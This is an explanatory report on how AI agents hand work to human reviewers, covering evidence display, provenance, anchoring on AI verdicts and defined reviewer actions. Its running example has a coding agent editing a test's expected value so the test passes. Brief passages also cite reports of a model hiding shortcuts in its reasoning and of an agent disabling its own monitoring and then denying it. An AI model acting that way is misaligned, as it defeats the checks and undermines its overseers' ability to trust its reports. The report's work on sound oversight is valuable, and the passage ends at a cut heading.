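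HANSEL first converts the agent's log into a standard list of the agent's observations, reasoning, actions and the pages it was on. A language model, GPT-5.4, then picks out the pages that the answer depended on and the important passages on each. Finally, HANSEL opens those pages in a live browser, repeats the agent's clicks, searches and filters, and highlights the passages in red.

Selecting pages saves the reviewer a lot of reading. Across 96 agent runs, the agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, but a person needed only 2.2 of them to verify the answer. HANSEL's selection had 80% precision and 86% recall, so it missed about one needed page in seven. About 16% of the highlighted passages were invalid, sometimes because the model had presented its own reasoning as content from the page. The court assistant's rule of discarding any quote that software cannot find in the source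 would catch many errors of that kind.

Fourteen people tested HANSEL on eight tasks, half of which had wrong answers. For comparison, they used a display with the agent's answer and ordinary source links. The agent's step-by-step log was available with both.

| Measure | Ordinary links | HANSEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time on tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers | 75% | 82% |
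| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. With ordinary links, participants often repeated the agent's work in a separate browser. With HANSEL, they gave half of their correct answers without leaving the tool. But some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, without looking closely at whether it had taken them correctly. Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy, as it did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of a list of requirements.

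HANSEL can also reveal that an answer has no evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia. The agent noted that it was "answering using domain knowledge" and did not base its answer on any page it had visited. When HANSEL has no evidence pages to show, the reviewer can see at once that the answer needs an independent check.

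A live page may change before the reviewer opens it. If someone rents the cheapest apartment overnight, the reviewer will see a different list from the one the agent saw. A handoff should therefore include a dated copy of the page along with the link, especially if someone may later have to justify the decision.

### Do people open the evidence?

Evidence is little use if the reviewer never looks at it. In earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked the links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the answer and got a very different result.

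The study's 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system predicted whether each claim was true or false and gave a confidence level. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants could open two documents that the prediction was based on before choosing whether to use the prediction or do more research. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

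Having the documents in the same window is a plausible reason, but the task may also have mattered. Participants were paid to assess claims, while ordinary users may just want an answer. In early trials without a time limit, some participants read the evidence so closely that they largely ignored the AI system. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question to make participants consider the system's prediction.

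People opened less of the evidence when they were given a written explanation. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% with one. The explanations did not measurably increase how often participants accepted wrong predictions. The rate was 36% without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the prediction and 32% with an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and these differences could be due to chance. The explanations referred to specific parts of the documents, which may have made errors easier to spot. Explanations without such references might be a worse substitute for the evidence.

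Everyone in the study had access to the documents, so it cannot show how much worse people would have done without them. It does suggest that a handoff should display the relevant passage next to the claim rather than behind a link to another website.

The reviewer should also be able to see who published a passage and when. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and participants complained that this made the evidence hard to trust. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its language and format, especially whether it contained statistics, but unreliable documents can contain statistics too.

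### Records that the system did not write

Provenance matters even more when the system under review could have written the evidence itself. The court assistant quotes filings that other people wrote, but a coding agent can create files, edit tests and write a report about its own work, and a handoff might cite any of these.

It helps to separate independent records from the agent's own account. An independent record comes from a person or program the agent does not control, such as the platform that logs its commands. The agent's own account includes its plan, written reasoning, final report and any notes it saved during the session.

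An agent's own account can be incomplete or false. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which a model came to mention fewer of its shortcuts in its written reasoning. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring component from a program and then told the user that it had not.

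A reviewer can still use the agent's account to decide where to look. If the payment agent wrote that changing the test would be quicker than finding the correct fee, that would be worth following up. But the reviewer shouldn't conclude that the agent took no shortcut just because it didn't mention one in its reasoning.

The sources in the payment case differ a lot in what they can establish:

| Source | Who produced it | What it can establish |
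| --- | --- | --- |
| Final report | The agent | What the agent claims to have done |
| Written reasoning | The agent | Possible reasons for the edit |
| Command log | The platform that ran the commands | What the agent did |
| Result of the edited test | The test server, using a value the agent chose | That the code agrees with that value |
| Fee schedule | The finance department | What the company charges |

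The test result is easy to misclassify, because the test server is independent of the agent but the expected value is not.

A note in the project can be just as misleading. Suppose the agent saves a file containing "Domestic card fee: $3.20" and later cites it as the reason for the edit. The citation would pass the court assistant's check because the file exists and the quote is exact. To prevent this, the handoff software should look up who created each source and when, and label anything the agent wrote or changed during the session as the agent's own account.

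Independent records can also be wrong, as the shopping-cart log was, but they are useful because their errors are less likely to match the agent's. This is only true if the agent cannot edit them, so the company needs to store the command log where the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

### Selective citation

Evidence can mislead even when every quote is genuine and independent. Suppose the fee increase applies only to foreign cards, as in the earlier example, and the finance department's announcement mentions this only in its second sentence. A handoff that quotes only the first sentence would support the agent's edit. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence picked in this way could be highly persuasive. Their participants were fairly alert to the problem, but the study used short documents, and the problem may be harder to notice in longer or more complex ones.

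A system that looks for support for a conclusion will tend to find it, so its citations can be selective without any intent to deceive. HANSEL's instructions, for example, tell the model to discard plans that the agent abandoned and report only the path that led to its answer. This keeps the evidence short, but an abandoned search may contain a fact that contradicts the answer.

One remedy is to search for contrary evidence separately. Warren and colleagues describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system presents evidence for and against each possible conclusion instead of recommending one. In the payment case, one search would look for signs that the domestic fee is $3.20 and another for signs that it is still $2.90. A different model should run the second search if possible, since the agent may repeat its own mistake. If a search finds nothing, the handoff should state that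 rather than list weak objections.

The company can also decide in advance which records each kind of handoff must include. If every change to a payment test comes with the current fee schedule, the agent can't leave it out. The court assistant has a similar safeguard, because lawyers and court staff chose the seven requirements before it read any case.

The reviewer also needs to know how thorough the search was. The court assistant reads only 4 or 10 of a file's roughly 55 pages for each part of a requirement. Worledge and colleagues report that it rarely missed relevant pages in the 20 cases they used for development, but "not found" could still mean the evidence was on a page it didn't retrieve.

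Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the chance that a document exists before anyone searches for it, and *r* the chance that the search would find it if it does. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the document exists is:

e × (1 − r) ÷ (e × (1 − r) + 1 − e)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a written schedule for the new fee. If the agent's search would find an existing schedule 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the agent searched only the project's code, and that search would find a schedule just 40% of the time, the chance is still about 38%. A reviewer who is told only that the agent found no schedule can't tell these two cases apart. The handoff should therefore list where the agent searched, the terms it used and any files it could not open.

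Every quote should link to its place in the full document, and the full trace should remain available. The reviewer can then read past the quote to the next sentence, which is the one that matters in the fee announcement. Reading around a quote takes time, so it makes sense to do it mainly for claims that could change the decision.

### Evidence for the payment test

For the payment test, software separate from the agent could assemble the following evidence:

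| Claim | Evidence that the reviewer can open | Who produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent changed the expected fee from $2.90 to $3.20 | The old and new lines of the test, side by side | The version-control system, which records every change to the code |
| The payment code charges $3.20 | A new run of the original test, which fails because the code returns $3.20 | The test server |
| On 1 October, the company's fee for a $100 domestic card payment was $3.20 | For: an announcement that the card fee rises to $3.20 on that date. Against: the fee schedule for 1 October, which lists $3.20 for foreign cards and $2.90 for domestic ones | The finance department |
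| The agent searched the project for a fee schedule and found none | The search command and its results, which cover only the project's own files | The platform's command log |

The software should add that it searched the project and the finance department's shared folder, but not emails or contracts with individual customers.

A reviewer who saw only the announcement would probably approve the agent's edit. But the schedule suggests that the increase applies only to foreign cards. If so, the code overcharges domestic customers by 30 cents on a $100 payment. Before relying on the schedule, the reviewer should open it and check that no later version had replaced it by 1 October.

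## Whether to show the system's own verdict

The evidence in the payment case suggests that the fee increase covers only foreign cards, so the agent's edit is probably wrong. The software that assembles the handoff could put this verdict at the top. A correct verdict might save the reviewer time. But if the software has misread the fee schedule, a reviewer who reads its verdict first may make the same mistake.

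### The argument on each side

The argument for showing the verdict has three premises:

- The system is often right, and sometimes more often than the reviewer.
- Reading a verdict is quicker than reaching one.
- Reviewers can tell good verdicts from bad ones, so they will follow the good ones and reject the rest.

The argument against showing it also has three:

- A reviewer improves on the system's decisions only in cases where the system is wrong and the reviewer is right.
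- Seeing a verdict pulls the reviewer's own judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring.
- An anchored reviewer will therefore repeat some mistakes that they would have caught alone.

Some arithmetic shows what has to be true for the verdict to help. Suppose a system is right in 88% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 75%, and their mistakes are independent:

| | System right | System wrong |
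| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer right | 660 | 90 |
| Reviewer wrong | 220 | 30 |

The system alone gets 880 cases right. To do better, a reviewer who sees its verdicts must correct more of the 90 cases than they get wrong among the 220. If they reject the wrong verdict in 80% of the 90 cases, they correct 72, so they must accept the correct verdict in more than 67% of the 220.

People in experiments fall well short of that. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched from their initial answer only 34% of the time when an AI system correctly disagreed with them, and kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the system was wrong. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would get about 807 cases right, more than the reviewer would alone but fewer than the system would alone.

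So the case for showing verdicts is weakest where it assumes that reviewers can tell good ones from bad. But in these datasets people ignored good advice more than they followed bad advice, so anchoring was not the main problem. They may have been harder to persuade because they already had their own answers.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, so the evidence is mostly about showing people a system's output. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

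| Comparison | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI system | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI system was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 (could be chance) |

The pattern appears in one set of experiments from the analysis, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems with 73% accuracy on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with AI help scored 69%, still below the system. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and people with AI help scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system.

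Newer AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, which the earlier analysis had not found. These associations are exploratory, and humans checked only small samples of the agents' work.

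The result for tasks where people outperform the system supports learning to defer, which sends reviewers only the cases they are likely to judge better than the system would.

### Ten displays of the same fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

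The researchers then trained a model to do the same job. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected exact quotes, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

The model was right on 87.7% of sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no other help, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority answer of several people raised this to 80.6%.

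Yet people were better on the sentences that the model found hard. Its confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences, and on these its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority answer. The published figures imply that the model was right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638. Sending only the 280 hard sentences to people therefore gives:

(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) ÷ 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

This beats the model alone by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

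They next tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the model's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw a "debate" made up of two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not.

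| Display | All 280 hard sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The other published averages imply the figure of 45%.)

Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right but caused over-reliance when it was wrong, whether or not the display included confidence. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but the drop was not quite statistically significant. The debate and the search results without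 selected quotes made little difference.

The evidence for the best display is weaker than it looks in the table. That display's advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023. If no display had any effect and the nine such comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. It is more certain that showing the full reasoning and verdicts causes over-reliance, with p-values below 0.001.

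The experiment also does not support the premise that verdicts save time. People were slower with each of the nine displays than with no help, presumably because they had more to read. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the full display.

### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority answer. The majority was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Using the majority answers for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the same routing with unassisted people.

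But the evidence may not have caused all of that gain. The round was open to people who had taken part before, and the researchers compared it with an earlier round of less practised people. In a later round, individuals with no help scored 74.1% on the hard sentences, up from 67.3%, and the evidence display no longer improved accuracy significantly. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

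Routing still helped in that later round, reaching 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence. Sending people the hard cases therefore had a more lasting benefit than any display did. These experiments used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and people would probably outperform a current model on fewer sentences.

### Why recommendations helped in the court study

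Law students in the court study by Worledge and colleagues were faster and more accurate with an assistant that showed recommendations alongside its citations. This seems to conflict with the fact-checking result, but several explanations are possible.

The most convincing is that the fact-checkers saw only hard cases. Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are right. From the table, the accuracy of people who see the evidence, reasoning and verdicts is:

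86a + 45(1 − a)

With evidence alone it is:

79.3a + 64(1 − a)

Evidence alone does better when *a* is below about 74%, and the full display does better above that. The model was right on only 60.5% of the hard sentences, whereas the court assistant handled every case and was more accurate than unassisted students. The calculation assumes that people react to verdicts the same way on easy and hard cases, which may not be true. But Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat the evidence display on sentences where the model was more confident.

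But the model alone did even better on those sentences. Showing the verdict therefore makes most sense when the system is reliable but a person has to decide anyway, as in a court.

The type of task may matter too. A student can check whether a filing contains a particular date by reading the highlighted passage. Someone checking a sentence against the web has to judge whether a source is reliable and whether it covers the whole claim. A wrong verdict plausibly does less harm when the reviewer can easily see that it is wrong, but neither study varied how easy the verdicts were to check.

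Training is a less convincing explanation. The law students had more training than the fact-checkers, who took only a short tutorial. But if skill protected people from bad verdicts, the practised fact-checkers should have coped better with the fullest display, and instead it made them less accurate. This does not rule the explanation out, because practice at rating sentences is not the same as legal training.

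The court study also never tested the quotes without the recommendations, so the quotes alone might have done better still.

### Evidence for and against each option

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluative AI, which gives arguments for and against each option, with an ordinary recommendation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people report illegal content, and the reports must give reasons. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany to look through a mock social media feed containing two illegal posts and choose the legal provision that each post broke.

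A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one recommended provision with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For everyone with AI help, the system was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the AI system was wrong | 46% | 74% |
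| Correct when the AI system was right | 86.7% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI system was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the system was wrong is large. The 4.7-point loss when it was right could be chance, but if it is real, the arguments produce more correct answers overall whenever:

28 × share wrong > 4.7 × share right

In both studies, showing a single verdict is the better choice only when the system is fairly reliable. In one, the system can be wrong in no more than about 14% of cases. In the fact-checking study, where the alternative is to show evidence without a verdict, the limit is about 26%. The exact numbers depend on the task.

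The arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech, and these mistakes are also the hardest to notice. The arguments helped even though the display still leaned towards the wrong answer, because the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and some other provisions had only minimal or placeholder text.

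People made better choices, but their written reasons were no better than those of people without AI help. When the system suggested too broad a provision, 92% of people who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance. If a reviewer's written reasons matter, the handoff needs to include separate support for writing them.

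This result is more encouraging than that of the debate in the fact-checking study, which did not improve accuracy. That debate was twice as long as the next longest display, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. A handoff that presents both sides should probably give one short, specific reason for each.

### A lower standard of evidence

A verdict can change a reviewer's decisions without changing how many they get right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore evidence and alternative interpretations without a recommendation, and a control group had no help.

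Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before answering "yes". Benk and Miller measured this with the decision criterion from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means the person accepts themes more readily.

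Suppose one reviewer accepts 70% of real themes and 10% of false ones, and another accepts 80% and 17%. If half the themes are real, their accuracy is almost the same, at 80% and 81.5%. But *c* is 0.38 for the first reviewer and 0.06 for the second, who accepts far more false themes. In the payment case, a reviewer with a lower standard for approving edits would let more wrong fees through, and an accuracy figure might not reveal it.

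People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as the control group. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with a plain recommendation. So a verdict can save time in some tasks, though here the people who saved time also applied a lower standard. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but did not prevent the shift to a lower standard.

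Advice can also discourage people from admitting they cannot tell. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by about 30 percentage points, and higher stakes did not measurably change this. The advice also lowered accuracy. A payment reviewer with no current fee schedule should withhold judgment, and a confident verdict from the system could make that less likely.

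Removing the system's findings has its own risks. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied reviewers who checked AI-generated video advertisements for errors in how the product looked. When the AI findings were on screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who later reviewed the same advertisements without the findings marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average. Reviews took a median of 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without.

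Nobody had established which scenes in that set had errors, so the extra marks probably include both real problems and over-reliance. On a separate set with independent labels, only 46% of the AI system's product flags were right. But one reviewer who worked without the findings marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the session and 12% in the last third, while speeding up sharply. The same reviewer's marks did not decline this way with the findings. Withholding the findings keeps a reviewer's judgments independent, though some of those judgments may be careless.

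### A passing check can act as a verdict

A handoff with no explicit recommendation may still contain something that reviewers treat as one. In the payment case, it is the statement that all tests pass.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

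Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of 71 attempts. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Lists of met requirements produced similar false confidence in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

Most participants did look further than the supplied checks, but many looked in the wrong place:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
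| --- | --- |
| Task had a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, and it gave another reassuring answer without testing the refund rule.

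A visible failure made people more careful, but the effect may have been brief. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks. When a correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The study used short tasks with planted defects and did not compare displays with and without a verdict. It does show that hiding the verdict is not enough, because a reviewer also has to know which evidence would settle the question. For the payment test, "all tests pass" should become "the code returns $3.20, the value the agent entered", which makes it clear that the pass does not show whether the fee is right.

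### Judging before seeing the verdict

The system can also withhold its verdict until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The reviewer's first judgment is then independent, and they can still use the verdict to correct a mistake.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that varied when doctors could use an AI system. The 70 doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the system from the start. The other recorded a diagnosis and next steps first, then saw the system's analysis and a comparison of its answers with their own.

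Doctors who saw the AI opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% before seeing the system's analysis and 82% after, and the difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI opinion first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. So this trial gives no sign that judging first makes doctors more accurate. The system alone scored at least as well as either group, so following its verdict usually helps in this setting.

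Judging first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 otherwise. The gap was not significant, but after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Judging first therefore added between 9% and 15% to the time per case.

The system in the trial also appeared to anchor on the doctor's answer, which it received along with the case, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A handoff system should therefore save its verdict before it receives the reviewer's answer, because their agreement may otherwise mean very little.

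Berger and colleagues propose keeping the two judgments separate throughout. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the second person would settle 310 disagreements. If that person is also right 75% of the time, whatever the case, the total is:

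660 + 0.75 × 90 + 0.75 × 220 ≈ 893

This is better than the system alone (880) and the reviewer who sees its verdicts (807). Real cases are less favourable, because people also tend to have difficulty with the cases the system gets wrong. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the system was right but only 47% when it was wrong. At those rates the total is about 858, which is better than showing the verdict but worse than the system alone.

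This method beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Berger and colleagues calculated the results by combining answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet shown that it works as well in a live workplace. The method also needs a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases.

The method has a more serious weakness for overseeing AI systems. When the system was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. Its average accuracy was higher because people accepted more of the system's correct answers. An organisation that uses reviewers mainly to catch rare, expensive AI errors might prefer a method with lower average accuracy that helps reviewers catch more of them.

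### What the payment reviewer should see first

The payment case reached a person because the software could not settle it automatically, so it resembles the hard sentences more than the full set of court cases. The company also doesn't know how often the software's verdicts are right in such cases. Until it does, the handoff should show the evidence first and the verdict afterwards:

1. The question: "On 1 October, was the fee for a $100 domestic card payment $3.20?" The reviewer can answer yes, no or cannot tell.
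2. The evidence on both sides: the announcement of the increase and the fee schedule, each open at the relevant passage.
3. A space for the reviewer's answer and the passage that supports it.
4. The software's verdict, which it saved earlier: "Probably not. The schedule lists $3.20 for foreign cards only."

A reviewer who had read only the first sentence of the announcement would answer yes, then see the verdict and learn that the schedule contradicts that answer. If the software had misread the schedule, the reviewer would already have their own answer to compare with the verdict. If the reviewer still disagrees with the verdict, a second person can review the case without seeing either answer.

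If the extra step lengthens a $40 review by 9% to 15%, it costs about $4 to $6. At $2,000 per wrong fee decision, it recovers that cost if it lowers the reviewer's chance of error by 0.3 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether it does so for reviews of this kind, and the trial with doctors gives reason to doubt it.

The company could find out by adding sessions with known errors and randomly choosing whether the verdict appears before or after the reviewer's answer. It should record wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because an average of the two could hide a lower standard of evidence. It should repeat the test as reviewers gain experience, since the display that helped new fact-checkers did little for experienced ones.

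## Defined actions: what the reviewer can decide

A reviewer who concludes that the domestic fee was still $2.90 has answered the question in the payment handoff, but somebody has to act on that answer. A handoff that ends with "please review" doesn't specify how that happens. The reviewer could spot the mistake, write a comment and close the page, and the edit might still go through because nobody had decided what effect a comment has.

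A defined action has a stated effect. The reviewer also needs to know whether they can undo it, who has the authority to take it, and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose the failing test was blocking the release of new payment code. The actions could then be:

| Action | Effect | Can the company undo it? | Who can take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | The test expects $3.20 and the release goes ahead | Partly: it can withdraw the release but must refund anyone it overcharged | Payments lead |
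| Reject | The test expects $2.90 again, the release stays blocked, and an engineer gets a task to repair the code | Yes | Any payments engineer |
| Refer | The release stays blocked while the finance department confirms the fee | Yes | Any payments engineer |

If nobody answers, the release stays blocked.

Being able to undo a mistake only helps if somebody notices it. Let *d* be the chance that the company notices a wrong approval early, *U* the cost of undoing it then, and *L* the full loss if it doesn't. The expected loss from a wrong approval is:

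d × U + (1 − d) × L

If such a mistake costs $100 to repair early and $2,000 otherwise, the expected loss is $290 when the company notices 90% of them early and $1,810 when it notices 10%. A wrong fee causes no error message, so the expected loss is probably closer to $1,810. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, requires human confirmation for every irreversible action, as does the A2H protocol. By this calculation, actions whose mistakes nobody would notice deserve similar treatment.

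### Four published designs

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes an escalation record for coding agents. The record includes the name of the person who owns the decision, the outcome at stake and the supporting evidence. It also includes the options, a recommendation and the reason the software can't decide, along with the paused work and the event that will resume it. The reviewer should be able to answer the question in one line.

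The escalation package in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes the saved state of the task. Elsewhere the book describes how software can pause a task for hours or days while a person decides, then resume it with the person's answer.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* lets an agent send a question with fixed options, a deadline and a default answer. In one example, a company's question-answering assistant asks the human resources team whether parental leave works the same way for adoption as for birth. The options are "yes", "no" and "case by case", which is the default. For finished work, reviewers can approve, reject, override (approve an edited version), abstain or escalate.

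*Spatial Action Review* (Mohinta and Cardona, 2026) presents a dashboard for checking AI analysis of electron microscope images. The model answers a question about part of an image and marks the mitochondria it detects with points that other software can use. A reviewer can accept the points, escalate the image to an expert, hold it for another check under a stricter threshold, or flag the prompt or model for revision.

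| | Escalation record | Escalation package | Typed question | Microscopy dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A named owner | A person | A named person or group | A supervisor, usually a scientist |
| Options | Listed, with a recommendation | Suggested next steps | Fixed list | Four fixed outcomes |
| Why a person must decide | Stated | Stated | Contained in the question | Left to the reviewer to judge from the image |
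| Work on hold | Named, along with what resumes it | Saved so that it can resume | The task that raised the question | None |
| If nobody answers | No default answer | No default answer | Default applies at the deadline | No deadline |

Choosing "accept" for a microscopy image records the outcome but doesn't send the points anywhere. The dashboard saves each outcome with the threshold in force, which makes old decisions easier to interpret because the threshold strongly affects which points pass. At the standard threshold, points pass if they cover at least half of the labelled mitochondria in the image. Among images where the model's written answer was correct, 54.4% had points that failed at this threshold. Raising it to 70% coverage increased that share to 75.4%.

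Nobody has shown that any of these designs improves reviewers' decisions. Jarmak runs a similar system but has not measured whether it saves time or catches more errors. The escalation package is a recommendation. CHAP has two working implementations that pass the same technical tests, which shows that different programs can exchange its messages, but comparative studies have yet to be done. Mohinta and Cardona ran their dashboard on 541 image regions and left its effect on reviewers to future work. For now, the reason to include each field is what can go wrong without it.

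### When nobody answers

Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody responds in time. This keeps work moving, but it also removes the review. Let *p* be the chance that the edit is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *D* the cost of keeping the work on hold. Approving by default is cheaper than waiting only when:

p × L < D

About 8% of sessions flagged by the payment rule have a real problem, and a wrong fee costs $2,000, so the expected cost of automatic approval is $160 per flagged session. If a day's delay costs $50, the company should wait. If the delay costs $500, automatic approval costs less than waiting, but paying a second reviewer $40 costs less than either.

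Automatic approval also fails when reviewers are busiest. If 40% of the last 109 flags had timed out, about 44 sessions would have gone through unread, including three or four of the nine with real problems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by suspending the agent until the person or system with authority responds.

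Waiting isn't always safe, though. If the new code were already live and the agent had asked permission to withdraw it, waiting would let the overcharging continue. The default should be whichever option does the least harm while everyone is away, and someone has to choose it separately for each kind of request.

The record should also distinguish abstaining from failing to respond in time. CHAP treats abstention as a separate event. Frequent abstentions suggest that reviewers lack evidence or authority, while frequent timeouts suggest that there are too few reviewers. Recording both as "no objection" would hide both problems.

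How much work stops during the wait also matters. Jarmak points out that if the agent keeps going, other work may already depend on a change by the time the reviewer rejects it. If everything stops, one doubtful case blocks unrelated work. For the payment test, it is enough to pause the release and anything that depends on the new expected value.

If the agent edits the file again after the reviewer opens it, the reviewer may approve a version they never saw. CHAP can prevent this by attaching the approval to a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file's exact content. Any later edit changes the hash, so the new version needs a new approval.

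### When the right answer is missing

Suppose a reviewer must choose between $2.90 and $3.20 for the domestic fee, but finance has just set it at $3.00. A reviewer in a hurry may pick $2.90 because it is closer, and the record will show that answer with no sign of doubt, even though the correct fee wasn't an option.

If the reviewer can only approve or reject the test edit, rejecting it restores the old expected value but leaves the code charging $3.20. The test fails again, and the next agent may make the same edit. The reviewer needs an action that also gets the code repaired, so "reject" in the payment case creates a repair task.

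Every list of options should include "something else" and "cannot tell". These also need defined effects, because software can't act reliably on a free-text comment. Both could keep the release blocked and send the case to a named person. If reviewers often choose "something else", the company should read their comments and add the missing option.

An option for every possibility would make the list slow to read. Two options are worth separating only if they lead to different results. "Reject: wrong fee" and "reject: outdated fee" have the same effect on the payment test, so they work better as reasons attached to a single "reject" action.

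### Reviewers without information or authority

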